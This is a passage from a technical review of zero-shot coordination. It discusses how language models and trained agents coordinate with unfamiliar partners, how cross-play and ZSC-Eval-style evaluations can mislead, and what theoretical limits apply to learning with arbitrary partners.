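When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models still did better than people at picking and about as well as people in Amsterdam. In Nottingham, people clearly did better at guessing and coordinating.

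The models matched mostly because their answers were already similar. They scored high on picking, but that task doesn't involve a partner, so those scores don't show an ability to coordinate. When people had to match instead of pick, their index rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, while neither model family gained more than 0.3 with the ordinary prompt.

A preference for the first option could also produce high scores in this experiment. Suppose a model always chooses the first of five options. Two runs with the same order always match, and two runs with different orders match about one time in five. If all 90 runs share three orders, any run has the same order as 29 of the other 89, so the expected index is

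5 × (29/89 × 1 + 60/89 × 1/5) ≈ 2.3

That is higher than the human average in either city and higher than all but one of the models' averages with the ordinary prompt. But two such models would do no better than chance if each saw a separately shuffled list.

### Where models and people choose differently

One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When people had to guess or coordinate, most chose Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Aharon and colleagues then tried a prompt that recommended the option most unlike the others. The models mostly switched to Ontario, the only Canadian province, and their coordination index reached 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88. But a model that chose Ontario would usually have failed to match a person.

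Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy as a prize. People overwhelmingly coordinated on money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71. The prompt to choose the most distinctive option raised the models' score to 3.25 but led them to "win nothing", so they again became more like each other but not more like people. On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime, while people who were guessing most often chose 2000.

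The culture prompt helped more when people shared an obvious custom. When choosing among five times of the week, people coordinated on Saturday night, while the models with the ordinary prompt split between two answers. With the culture prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74. This prompt also changed the stated partner from another language model to a person from Nottingham, which may explain part of the improvement.

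GPT-oss can reason at low, medium or high effort, but higher effort didn't clearly improve the score and sometimes lowered it. The longer explanations often ended with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first item in a shuffled list. With the culture prompt and high effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year. That is a real connection to the city, but most people used a different one.

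Aharon and colleagues also mixed human answers with answers from GPT-oss-120B. When the task was to coordinate, the mixed group's index was lower than the index for people alone, by 0.87 in Nottingham and 0.54 in Amsterdam. The culture prompt reduced these gaps to 0.49 and 0.09, but people still coordinated better without the model.

### Dividing things without discussing them

In the Bargaining Table game, several discs lie on a 9-by-9 board, where each of the two players also has a square. Each player privately assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

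Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of 93 students. Two people earned a combined 51.5 points across the games, while a person and GPT-oss earned about 61. A simple program that assigned each disc to the nearest player earned 66 or 76 with a person, depending on which seat it took. A greedy program that claimed every disc earned 26 or 30. With the ordinary prompt, human partners averaged 32.0 points with GPT-oss-120B and 18.8 with GPT-oss-20B. More reasoning did not reliably improve results here either.

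The researchers also asked models to predict from a map where 65 missing hikers had been found. Advising the models to consider landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a prominent feature, the advice reduced the error by 170 metres from an average of 2,580. But GPT-5.5 made that judgement after seeing the true location, so a search team couldn't know in advance when to use the advice.

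### Copies of one model

Two copies of a model have more in common than any two people do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether copies can use this similarity to coordinate without communicating. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 smaller models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They told each copy that the other players were running the same model, and each copy then gave a probability for every action in a single round of play.

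The score compares a pair's combined payoff a with the payoff N in the worst symmetric equilibrium, one in which both players follow the same strategy:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a is at least N

s = (a − N) / (N − W) if a is below N

O is the best possible combined payoff and W the worst. A score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 is no improvement on that equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible result.

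Suppose two players each choose between two actions, and the pair earns a point for matching. If both toss coins, they average ½, the payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium. Copies that always choose the same action earn 1, so their score is (1 − ½) / (1 − ½) = 1. If the pair instead earns the point for choosing different actions, tossing coins still averages ½, but copies that always choose the same action earn 0, so their score is (0 − ½) / (½ − 0) = −1.

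In the experiments, most of the smaller models scored above 0 in games that reward matching, but several scored below −0.5 in games that reward choosing differently. Copies of a model with the same information tend to reason to the same role. To take different roles reliably, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a player number and a rule for using it. Otherwise, they can only choose at random, and will sometimes choose the same role.

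The two hosted models did much better. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four. Varying the number of actions from two to ten made little difference.

Adding players made the task harder. In the team games, two teams of two or three interchangeable agents played together. With two actions, most of the smaller models scored below 0 in three of the six types of game. With three actions, nearly all scored below 0 in nearly every type. Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two best models in the team games, fell from 0.13 to −0.12 in the team version of the coordination game. One possible reason is that each agent has more possibilities to consider, since a team of three can split between two actions in four ways but among three actions in ten.

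Sinishaw and colleagues left the two hosted models out of the team games because of cost, so the decline may not apply to stronger models. Every copy was also told that it was playing with the same model. The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether this information helped the copies match.

### Different developers and generations

Models can be similarly good at coordinating without preferring the same options. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. In the coordination games, the models matched their partners in 62% to 85% of rounds, with no consistent difference between developers.

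Most of these games lasted ten rounds or more, and the models could see all the earlier choices, so they could have built a convention during play. Nine of the most advanced models played only with fixed strategies, such as always choosing option A. The category also included matching pennies, in which one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The narrow range of scores is therefore weak evidence that models from different developers would make the same choices at a first meeting.

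The models differed far more in games where a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. They also changed between generations, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, but rising from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures measure willingness to cooperate when interests conflict, not whether models find the same option obvious, but they show that a developer's next model may behave very differently from its last.

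### Using a language model to guide another agent

A language model can also help other agents settle on a convention while they train. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) let a person describe the convention in a written instruction. In their game Say-Select, Alice can see which of five balls are worth 1 point and which are worth −1, but Bob can't. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob takes a ball or ends the game. Each ball Bob takes goes back on the table with a value of −1.

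Many codes work equally well, but the natural one is for Bob to take the ball Alice names and stop when she repeats a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't favor this code, so Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "Select the same number as Alice." At each step, a language model reads the instruction and a description of the situation and gives each action a probability p. These probabilities are called a prior because they favor some actions before the agent has learned which ones earn the most reward.

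In their version of Q-learning, the agent estimates the value Q(h, a) of taking action a after history h. It updates the estimate as follows:

Q(h, a) ← R + γ Q(h′, a′)

a′ = the action that maximises Q(h′, a′) + λ log p(a′ | h′, instruction)

R is the reward, γ the discount factor, h′ the history after the action and λ the weight on the language model's advice. During training, the agent also uses the second line to choose its moves, except for occasional random moves.

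Suppose Alice says 3, and Bob has learned that taking ball 3 and taking ball 5 are both worth 1 point. The language model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.05. Adding λ times the log probability to each value, with λ = 0.1, gives totals of about 0.98 and 0.70, so Bob takes ball 3. He would take ball 5 only if it were worth at least 0.28 points more. Training runs with the same instruction therefore tend towards the same code, but the agent can still go against the language model when another action is worth enough more. This is useful in Say-Select, where a language model with about 6 billion parameters couldn't correctly determine when to stop.

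Hu and Sadigh report that their agents learned the natural code in Say-Select. In Hanabi, different instructions produced equally strong agents with different strategies, and people played better with an agent when they knew its instruction. So the method relies on an explicit agreement as well as on the language model's sense of what is natural. According to the review *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), adding the language model's prior to agents after training did not meaningfully improve them, so the prior has to be used during training.

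### Language models as players

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) had language models play Hanabi, Overcooked and two chase games. In three of the five Overcooked kitchens, GPT-4-turbo playing with a copy of itself scored higher than agents trained by self-play or in a population. In one of these, Counter Circuit, it scored 160, while the trained agents scored 122 and 140. However, the language model only had to choose high-level actions such as "pick up onion". A separate program removed impossible actions and turned the chosen ones into individual steps.

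The models also worked with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked without extra training, but they did worse in Hanabi, where they had to consider what their partner knew. To find out why, Agashe and colleagues wrote 198 questions about 66 situations from the four games. The models were best at understanding the surroundings, worse at inferring a partner's intentions and worst at choosing the next joint move. In one chase game, asking GPT-4-turbo to interpret its partner's behaviour before acting raised its success rate from 50% to 83%, though each figure comes from only six games. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

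### Why do the models match?

Models might match because they have learned what people find obvious, because they had similar training, or because they favour the same position in a list. These explanations make different predictions:

| Reason for matching | Lists in different orders | Models from different developers | A human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas of what stands out | Still match | Still match | Match |
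| Similar training | Still match | Match less often | May not match |
| Position in the list | Match only by chance | Match if they see the same order and favour the same position | Match only if the person favours that position too |

Aharon and colleagues found evidence for all three. The culture prompt succeeded with Saturday night, which shows that the models had learned something about human customs, even though the ordinary prompt didn't bring it out reliably. Models from the same family matched each other substantially better than models from different families, as the similar-training explanation predicts. The answers to the question about Florida and Ontario show the effect of list order.

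Sinishaw and colleagues tried to remove the effect of order by rotating the labels between trials, which keeps a model that always chooses the first option from repeatedly picking the best one. But if both copies of the model see the same rotated list, they can still match by choosing the first option. Only shuffling the list separately for each player would prevent this.

The losses in the mixed groups are the most direct evidence against relying on models and people to find the same options obvious. Testing models only with each other would miss these losses, because models that all choose Ontario score as well as people who all choose Florida.

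## How should coordination with unseen partners be measured?

Any coordination score depends on which partners the agent meets, and on how researchers combine the results.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

Suppose a researcher trains three pairs of agents, A, B and C, in separate runs of the same program, then tests the first player from each run with the second player from every run.

| | Second player from A | Second player from B | Second player from C |
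|---|---|---|---|
| First player from A | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| First player from B | 14 | 18 | 9 |
| First player from C | 0 | 9 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average (20 + 18 + 10) / 3 = 16. The cross-play score is the average of the other six cells, (16 + 0 + 14 + 9 + 0 + 9) / 6 = 8. The gap between the two averages is therefore 8.

The cross-play average does not show that A and C score zero together. A method that scored 8 in all six cells would have the same average, but its agents would never fail completely. If a zero means that two cars crashed, the second method is much better.

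In *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), some agents from separate training runs formed clusters. They scored nearly as well with others in their cluster as with their training partners, but close to zero with agents outside it, so an average over all pairs doesn't describe either result.

A small number of runs can also give a misleading average. One bad run in a three-by-three matrix affects four of the six cross-play cells. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, so a researcher who trains only a few agents may miss a cluster. Eight runs can form 28 pairs, but the results aren't independent, because each run appears in seven pairs. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pair when they estimate the error, a method they took from Forkel and colleagues. This doesn't change the expected average, but it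 makes the margin of error more accurate.

### Allowing for a partner's skill

The first player from B scores 14 with A's second player and 9 with C's, so it seems to work better with A. But C's second player earns only 10 even with the partner it trained with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, correct for this by dividing the agent's score by the score of the partner's best response:

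normalised score = J(π, ρ₂) / J(BR(ρ₂), ρ₂)

Here π is the agent and ρ₂ the partner. If the diagonal of the matrix fairly estimates what a best response to each partner would score, B's first player earns 14/20 = 0.70 of the best possible score with A's second player and 9/10 = 0.90 with C's.

The weakness is that researchers have to estimate the best response. Suppose a new agent scores 14 with C's second player. The best response must then score at least 14, not 10, and B's normalised score with C falls from 0.90 to 9/14 = 0.64, although B's play hasn't changed.

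A normalised score can also overstate how well an agent coordinates if its partner does all the work. With the most independent teammates that Jing and colleagues used, even an agent that acts at random would get a normalised score of about 0.9 or more in several kitchens. Reporting a random agent's score with the same partners would reveal this.

Wang and colleagues use the inter-quartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes the average more stable but can hide failures. An agent that scores 0 with four of 20 partners and 0.8 with the rest has an ordinary mean of 0.64 but an inter-quartile mean of 0.8.

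*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) separates skill from teamwork in another way. Its benchmark scores a language model only on tasks it can complete alone. The model does each task once with a scripted teammate who causes no trouble and once with a teammate who creates a problem, such as by withholding a key fact. The difference between the two scores shows how well the model handles the problem. However, a stronger model passes more tasks alone and may therefore face harder ones in the team test, so scores aren't strictly comparable between models.

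### What each kind of test partner can show

| Test partners | What a good score supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds of the same method | The agent doesn't depend on the accidents of one training run | Whether the agents agree only because they share a method |
| Agents from other algorithms | The agent can work with the methods in that pool | How it does with other methods, or with people |
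| Hand-written programs | The agent copes with behaviours that the designer chose | How it copes with behaviours the designer didn't think of |
| Human proxies | The agent suits partners who play like the people recorded | Whether people would react to the agent as the proxies do |
| People | The agent works with people like the participants, on that task | How it does with other groups, on other tasks or over a longer time |

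Zero-shot coordination assumes that separate developers implement the same method, but most researchers test only agents trained by one program with different random seeds. To check whether this matters, Wolski and colleagues built 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as the number of network layers and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each version eight times on the card game Yokai. They discarded the 11 versions that played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so a mismatch in these details made no noticeable difference.

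That result supports the usual test, but it covers only one game and one method, and one team wrote all the versions. Separate developers might disagree about something more basic, such as which symmetries the task has.

Pairing agents from different algorithms is a harder test. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, called this inter-algorithm cross-play and found that other-play and off-belief learning did poorly on it in Hanabi. In the Hanabi competitions of 2018 and 2019, the winning score was 20.6 when agents played with copies of themselves but only 13.2 in mixed teams.

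The result depends heavily on the pool of partners. Lucas and Allen point out that a pool made up mostly of zero-shot coordination methods may favour such methods, and that scores from different pools can't be compared. They therefore added a second measure, which pairs each zero-shot method only with agents from ordinary self-play methods.

Lucas and Allen consider inter-algorithm cross-play the best predictor of how an agent would do with people, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Allen works, but they didn't test their own method with people. An earlier experiment by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues gives their view some support, since people strongly disliked a Hanabi agent that had excellent scores with partners trained from other seeds. But off-belief learning, which did poorly in Lucas and Allen's test, later had the highest two-player score with the human proxies in Hanabi. An agent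 may fail with self-play partners because those partners use private codes that no person would use, so neither kind of cross-play can replace a test with people.

### Choosing partners that need different responses

A large set of test partners may not be varied. Wang and colleagues found that populations trained with different seeds, settings and network designs still learned similar behaviour. To get more variety, *ZSC-Eval* selects partners in three steps.

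First, the program generates candidates by adding random preferences to the ordinary reward, much as hidden-utility self-play does. A candidate in Overcooked might gain 10 points for picking up a dish or lose 20 for picking up an onion. Each candidate has preferences about at most three kinds of event and still earns the ordinary reward, which discourages sabotage. The program trains a best response alongside each candidate and drops any pair that can't deliver a soup.

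Second, it selects candidates whose best responses differ. Two partners may behave differently but need the same response, in which case the second adds little to the test. The program counts what each best response does during a game and puts the counts in a list θ. It then calculates the similarity of every two lists,

Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

and looks for a set of partners with a large determinant of K. For two partners, the determinant is K₁₁K₂₂ − K₁₂K₂₁. If both best responses have the list (1, 0), it is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0. If one has (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), it is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1, so the program prefers the second pair. In Overcooked, it chose up to 30 partners from as many as 194 candidates.

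Third, it adds earlier copies of the chosen partners, which score about half as much with their best responses, so that the test includes partners of varying skill.

To check the test against people, Wang and colleagues collected usable results from 145 participants, who each played 14 games of about a minute. They ranked five training methods by their scores with these participants and compared this ranking with those from three sets of artificial partners. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical.

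| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval* | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Trained self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the ranking from self-play partners matched the human ranking poorly, mainly because COLE came first with those partners but fourth with people. These results favour *ZSC-Eval*, but each correlation compares only five methods in one kitchen. Ordinary self-play also came last with all three sets of partners, as it did with people, and last place was the easiest position to predict.

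The test may favour hidden-utility self-play, since that method trains agents with partners built in nearly the same way as the test's. It ranked first in 48% of the Overcooked comparisons, more than any other method. Its success isn't just a product of the test, since it also did best with people in Counter Circuit, though it came third with people in Coordination Ring.

*ZSC-Eval* also found that the methods did worse, relative to a best response, with the more skilled half of the partners. Raw scores could hide this, because a skilled partner can raise the team's score even when the agent cooperates badly.

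### Teams with several strangers

An agent in a team of five may have between one and four teammates it has never met. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended Overcooked to larger teams to test such cases. Its method, N-XPlay, trains N − X copies of one agent together with X partners from a varied population, where N is the team size. The copies have to learn to work with each other and with these partners at the same time.

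In teams of two, N-XPlay did better than self-play on average when one player was a stranger. In teams of five, self-play did better with one stranger, and N-XPlay did better only when at least three of the five were strangers. Four agents that know each other well can often complete the task without the fifth. In a kitchen where everyone could work independently, self-play did well regardless of the number of strangers.

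A single score for a five-player team means little unless researchers say how many of the players were strangers. Abderezaei and colleagues' comparison of N-XPlay with self-play somewhat favours N-XPlay, because they plotted the best of its several versions.

### The same tuning for every method

*JaxAHT* compares methods for ad hoc teamwork after tuning each method's settings, such as the learning rate, with similar effort. It uses five tasks: Level-Based Foraging on a 7-by-7 and a 12-by-12 grid, the Overcooked kitchens Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks.

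For each method and task, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings, except for Fictitious Co-Play, which had only 90 possible combinations, so they tried them all. They chose the combination that scored best with a set of validation partners, then tested it with different partners, so no method could gain from settings tuned to the test partners.

They also controlled the amount of training. Methods that create partners trained for 195 million steps in total, or 390 million in Coordination Ring, where learning is slower. Methods that train one agent with existing partners trained for 30 million, or 60 million in Coordination Ring. They trained each method with five seeds and reported normalised scores. The test partners included hand-written programs, agents from several training methods and, in Overcooked and foraging, agents based on human play.

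No method did best on every task. ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one task. COLE was often the weakest. Fictitious Co-Play and TrajeDi did surprisingly well, given that researchers developed several later methods to overcome their limitations.

The researchers also tested whether an explicit model of the partner helps. They compared LIAM and MeLIBA, which learn to describe their partner, with PPO, a standard learning method that does not. In Overcooked, MeLIBA did much better than PPO, and LIAM did better in Cramped Room. All three were about equal on the foraging tasks, but LIAM and MeLIBA did much worse than PPO in small Hanabi. The researchers suggest that a model helps in Overcooked because the cooks take different roles, so the right response depends heavily on the partner. Elsewhere, learning to describe the partner may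 interfere with learning to score.

The researchers also ran into the problem with normalised scores. They had estimated the best-response score for each partner by training a PPO agent with that partner alone, then raising the estimate if an agent trained for another partner did better. Some agents in the benchmark still beat these estimates with partners they had never met, apparently because practice with many partners had taught them skills that are hard to learn from one. The researchers raised the estimates again before calculating the final scores. Methods such as BRDiv, L-BRDiv and COLE may also be affected, because they rely on estimated best responses during training.

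The test partners weren't entirely neutral, because two of the three strongest methods had trained their agents with partners similar to some of them. Some test partners came from CoMeDi, and others from IPPO, which also trains the partners in Fictitious Co-Play. The study also left out full Hanabi, because searching for settings would have taken too much computation, and didn't test the agents with people.

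### What this means for earlier claims

A researcher who tunes a new method carefully but runs an older one with its default settings may mistake better tuning for a better method. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and their normalised scores across different settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the researcher uses the best of 140 settings for the new method and a typical setting for the older one, the new method will appear better by about 0.13 on average.

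Tuning can matter much more than this. In four-player Hanabi, a larger entropy bonus greatly improved ordinary IPPO. In Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could still improve with an entropy coefficient as high as 0.50. The earlier studies that they knew of had used at most 0.1, and sometimes as little as 0.005, so they may have underrated IPPO.

This doesn't make the earlier results wrong. If people scored well with an agent, that agent worked with those people, however its developers chose the settings. Experiments that remove one part of a method and keep everything else the same are also fairly reliable, though the reduced version may need different settings to do its best. Claims that rank whole methods by small differences in score are doubtful, especially when the developers of one method ran the comparison. Fictitious Co-Play, published in 2021, was still among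 the three strongest methods in 2026 once all of them had similar tuning, so the published improvements over it may amount to less progress than they seem to.

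## Could one agent coordinate with every partner?

No agent can coordinate with every possible partner at a first meeting, and two partners are enough to prove it. One always goes left and the other always goes right. The agent earns 1 if it makes the same choice as its partner and 0 if it doesn't, and nothing tells it beforehand which partner it has. If it goes left with probability p, it earns p on average with the first partner and 1 − p with the second. Its average over the two is

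[ p + (1 − p) ] / 2 = ½

whatever p is. More training can't change this, because the agent has to choose before it has seen its partner do anything. With N options and one such partner for each, the average falls to 1/N. Left and right also form the minimum coverage set for this game, so an agent can know a best response to every partner and still not know which one to use.

The figure of ½ applies when the two partners are equally likely. If nine partners in ten go left, an agent that goes left earns 0.9 on average.

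### What changes if the partners meet again

Over ten rounds, an agent that sees its partner's choices can do much better. It goes left in the first round and then copies its partner's previous choice. The first round fails half the time, so the agent averages 9.5 out of 10, or 99.5 out of 100 over 100 rounds.

This rule fails if the partner uses it too. If one starts on the left and the other on the right, and each copies the other's last move, they swap sides every round and never match. The agent can solve this problem by tossing a coin after each miss to decide whether to stay or switch. Each round until the first match then has an even chance of success, whether the partner never moves, copies or also tosses coins. The expected number of misses is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. With a partner who never moves, this takes half a round longer on average than copying, but it also works with the other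 two types of partner. Craig Boutilier proposed a method of this kind in 1999, in which agents choose at random among the best actions until they coordinate.

A partner who never forgives a mismatch defeats this rule as well. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, add a safe option for the partner:

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner plays safe |
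|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One partner goes left for as long as the agent does, but plays safe for ever once the agent has gone right. The other does the same with left and right swapped. Over ten rounds, the agent can earn 20 if it guesses correctly at the start. If it guesses wrongly, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, so its average over the two partners is 14.5. However long the game lasts, that average can't exceed 1.5 per round, although the agent could earn 2 per round with either partner if it knew which one it had. The agent can tell which partner it has after its first move, but after a wrong guess that partner plays safe for the rest of the game.

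Loftin and Oliehoek admit that such partners may seem unrealistic when both sides want to cooperate. But they think an agent might reasonably retreat to a safe strategy if its partner's first moves weren't what it expected.

### Why forgiving partners are not enough

Loftin and Oliehoek next ask what happens if the partner always forgives. They measure failure by regret, which compares the agent's long-run average reward with what it could have earned by repeating one action from the start:

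regret = [ the highest V(a, φ) over all actions a ] − V(π, φ)

Here φ is the partner's strategy, π is the agent's, and V is the long-run average reward per round.

Earlier algorithms can guarantee zero regret if the partner is "flexible", meaning that the agent can judge how well an action works after a fixed trial period, whatever has happened before. Many ordinary learners aren't flexible. In fictitious play, for example, a player chooses the best response to how often its partner has taken each action so far. If the agent has gone left 100 times, it must go right more than 100 times before such a partner follows. The more often it has gone left, the longer this takes, so no fixed trial period is always long enough.

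Loftin and Oliehoek therefore require only that the partner be "open-ended". If the agent commits to an action for ever, its average reward eventually settles at the same value, whatever happened earlier. Fictitious play meets this condition in games with a common goal. But even this promise of forgiveness isn't enough. In a game with N options, where a match pays 1 and a mismatch 0, every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner with whom its regret is at least

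½ × [ (N − 2)/N − δ ]²

where N is at least 3 and δ can be as small as one likes. With ten options, the bound is about 0.32, and it approaches ½ as the number of options grows.

The proof designs the partner around the agent. If the agent always settles on one option eventually, the partner chooses at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. With ten options, there must be at least one, say option 7, that the agent settles on at most a tenth of the time. After this random phase, the partner chooses 7 whenever the agent chose 7 in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. An agent that always chose 7 would earn 1 per round in the long run, but this agent has usually settled on another option and earns an average of 0.1 per round.

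An agent that never stops exploring has the opposite problem: it nearly always leaves an option too soon. Whenever it tries a new option, the partner predicts how long it will stay, chooses at random for that long, and only then starts to match. The agent earns about 0.1 per round, though it would have earned 1 by staying with any of its options. If an agent decides at random whether it will ever settle, the proof uses whichever of the two partners causes more regret, which gives the weaker bound above.

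Nobody would build these partners, which mostly act at random and need to know the agent's program in detail. For agents that may or may not settle, programming the partner may be impossible. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could avoid regret with every open-ended partner that a computer can run. Their theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't show that an agent will fail with the partners it is likely to meet.

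Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. A partner who is certain that the agent will go left gains nothing from an elaborate threat, because going left is less complicated and earns just as much. A partner who is unsure what the agent will do has a reason to adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek haven't yet shown that an agent can learn to cooperate with all partners who are rational in this sense.

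### Predicting a partner and responding well

An agent can also hold a belief about its partner's strategy and update it by Bayes' rule. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players whose beliefs are compatible with the strategies in use eventually predict future play accurately. If they also choose best responses to their beliefs, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. The simplest way to make an agent's beliefs compatible is to give the partner's true strategy positive probability.

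The agent can learn to predict its partner even if it starts by giving the partner's true strategy only a small probability. Suppose that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the strategy involves no chance. The probability the agent assigns to the partner's whole sequence of moves can then never fall below 1/1,000. Each time the agent gives the partner's actual next move a probability of ½ or less, this probability at least halves. Ten such failures would take it below 1/1,000, so there can be at most nine, however long the game lasts.

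Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Two hunters who always hunt hare can predict each other perfectly and never catch a stag. An agent that has provoked the unforgiving partner can correctly predict that the partner will play safe for ever.

No belief can predict every partner. John Nachbar proves this with a partner who does the opposite of what the agent predicts. If the agent gives "left" a probability of ½ or less, the partner goes left, and otherwise it goes right. The agent's forecast is wrong by at least ½ in every round. This is an extreme case of an agent whose list of teammate types leaves out its partner's true type.

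Settling for a list of reasonable strategies also causes a problem, as Nachbar (1997) found in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*. The 1996 working paper illustrates it with two players who gain 1 when their choices match and lose 1 when they don't. Each expects the other to choose heads every time, tails every time, or at random. The best response, which isn't on this list, is to pick either side in the first round and then keep choosing whatever the partner chose in that round. If both players do this and start with different sides, they swap sides in the second round and stay there, so they never match. Each has seen the other change once, which only the random strategy allows, so each concludes that its partner is choosing at random and sees no reason to change.

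Adding the new strategy to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the best response to the longer list is even more complicated. Nachbar's theorem covers lists that are "neutral", which roughly means that they are symmetric across players and actions and include trivial variations of every strategy. One example is the set of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out. In many games, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy on such a list and also find their own best response on it. This is because for any predictable strategy on a neutral list, the list also contains another that makes the first do badly in every round. A player who considers the first strategy optimal must be practically certain that the partner won't use the second, and so can't learn to predict it.

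Nachbar later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). However, Norman points out in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that players only need to be able to learn each other's optimal play, not everything on the list. With this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games. For partners with a common goal, the conflict between predicting and responding well is therefore a reason to choose the list carefully, but it doesn't prove that learning must fail.

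### Learning from partners who already cooperate

An agent has a better chance if its partners come from a group whose members already cooperate with each other. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, study such groups in games with a fixed number of rounds. The players may have different, private preferences, so the results aren't limited to partners with a common goal. Members of the group meet two conditions:

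- They are consistent. Against any partner, a member does nearly as well as it would have done by repeating its best single action.
- They are compatible. Any two members do about as well together as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both.

Each condition is needed. Consistent players can get stuck in a poor equilibrium, and watching them won't teach an agent how to do better. Compatible players who aren't consistent may punish a single mistake forever, so an outsider would have to imitate a member perfectly.

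Even together, the two conditions don't ensure success at a first meeting. The members might begin with a secret handshake, a sequence of moves that shows each player what the other wants. With two possible actions per round and a ten-round handshake, an outsider who guesses has one chance in 1,024 of getting its own part right. If it fails, the members treat it as an impostor and play safe.

Loftin and colleagues therefore let the agent study recordings of members playing together. The agent imitates a member for the first m rounds, long enough to get through the handshake and settle into good joint play. It then uses the play so far to calculate a suitable mixture of actions, and commits to that mixture for the rest of the game. A consistent partner will adjust to this mixture and do about as well as before, or better.

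Data are the main cost. With N actions, |Θ| possible sets of preferences and K recorded games, the imitated opening differs from a real one by at most

N^(2(m+1)) × |Θ| × m² × log K / K

on a scale where 0 means that the two are indistinguishable. Take two actions and one set of preferences. To guarantee a difference of at most 0.1, the formula asks for about 17 million recorded games if m is 5, and more than 100 billion if m is 10. For an agent that imitated all of a 100-round game, the number would have more than 60 digits. These are guarantees for the worst case, and an agent may need far fewer recordings if members usually open in similar ways.

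Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Loftin and colleagues show that the number of different openings an agent may need to have seen before facing a handshake of k rounds grows like N^(2k). Their proof ends with N^(3k) instead, which can't be right because only N^(2k) different openings exist.

### When the designers have different versions of the task

Zero-shot coordination avoids the impossibility results by assuming that the partner's designer has the same task and uses the same training method, rather than allowing arbitrary partners. Both assumptions are natural for Hanabi, where everyone can read the rules, but they are harder to defend elsewhere.

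For agents that learn in simulation, a commonly known task means that every developer has an identical simulator. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (Anwar, Pandian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of rescue robots from several manufacturers in an earthquake zone, each with its own sensors and its own model of the surroundings. Even small differences can make a good method fail. If two developers measured the rewards of the ten levers with slight errors, no two levers would appear to have exactly the same reward. Other-play would then find no symmetries and choose the lever with the highest measured reward, which might be a different one for each developer.

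In noisy zero-shot coordination, two agents each receive a different inaccurate version of the true task. Their developers share only the probabilities of the possible tasks and of the possible errors. Anwar and colleagues turn this into an ordinary Dec-POMDP by treating the true task as a hidden part of the state and each agent's version as a private observation. Existing methods, including other-play, then work on this larger problem without changes.

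They tested this with three levers whose true rewards average 5. If both agents pull the same lever, they earn its true reward, and if they pull different levers, they lose 2. If the true rewards are 6, 5.5 and 3, one agent might see 5.8, 6.1 and 3.2 while the other sees 6.3, 5.2 and 2.8. Each would pull the lever that looks best to it, so they would choose different levers and lose 2. In a version with 16 rounds, the agents can see each other's previous choice, so a badly informed agent can follow a well-informed one.

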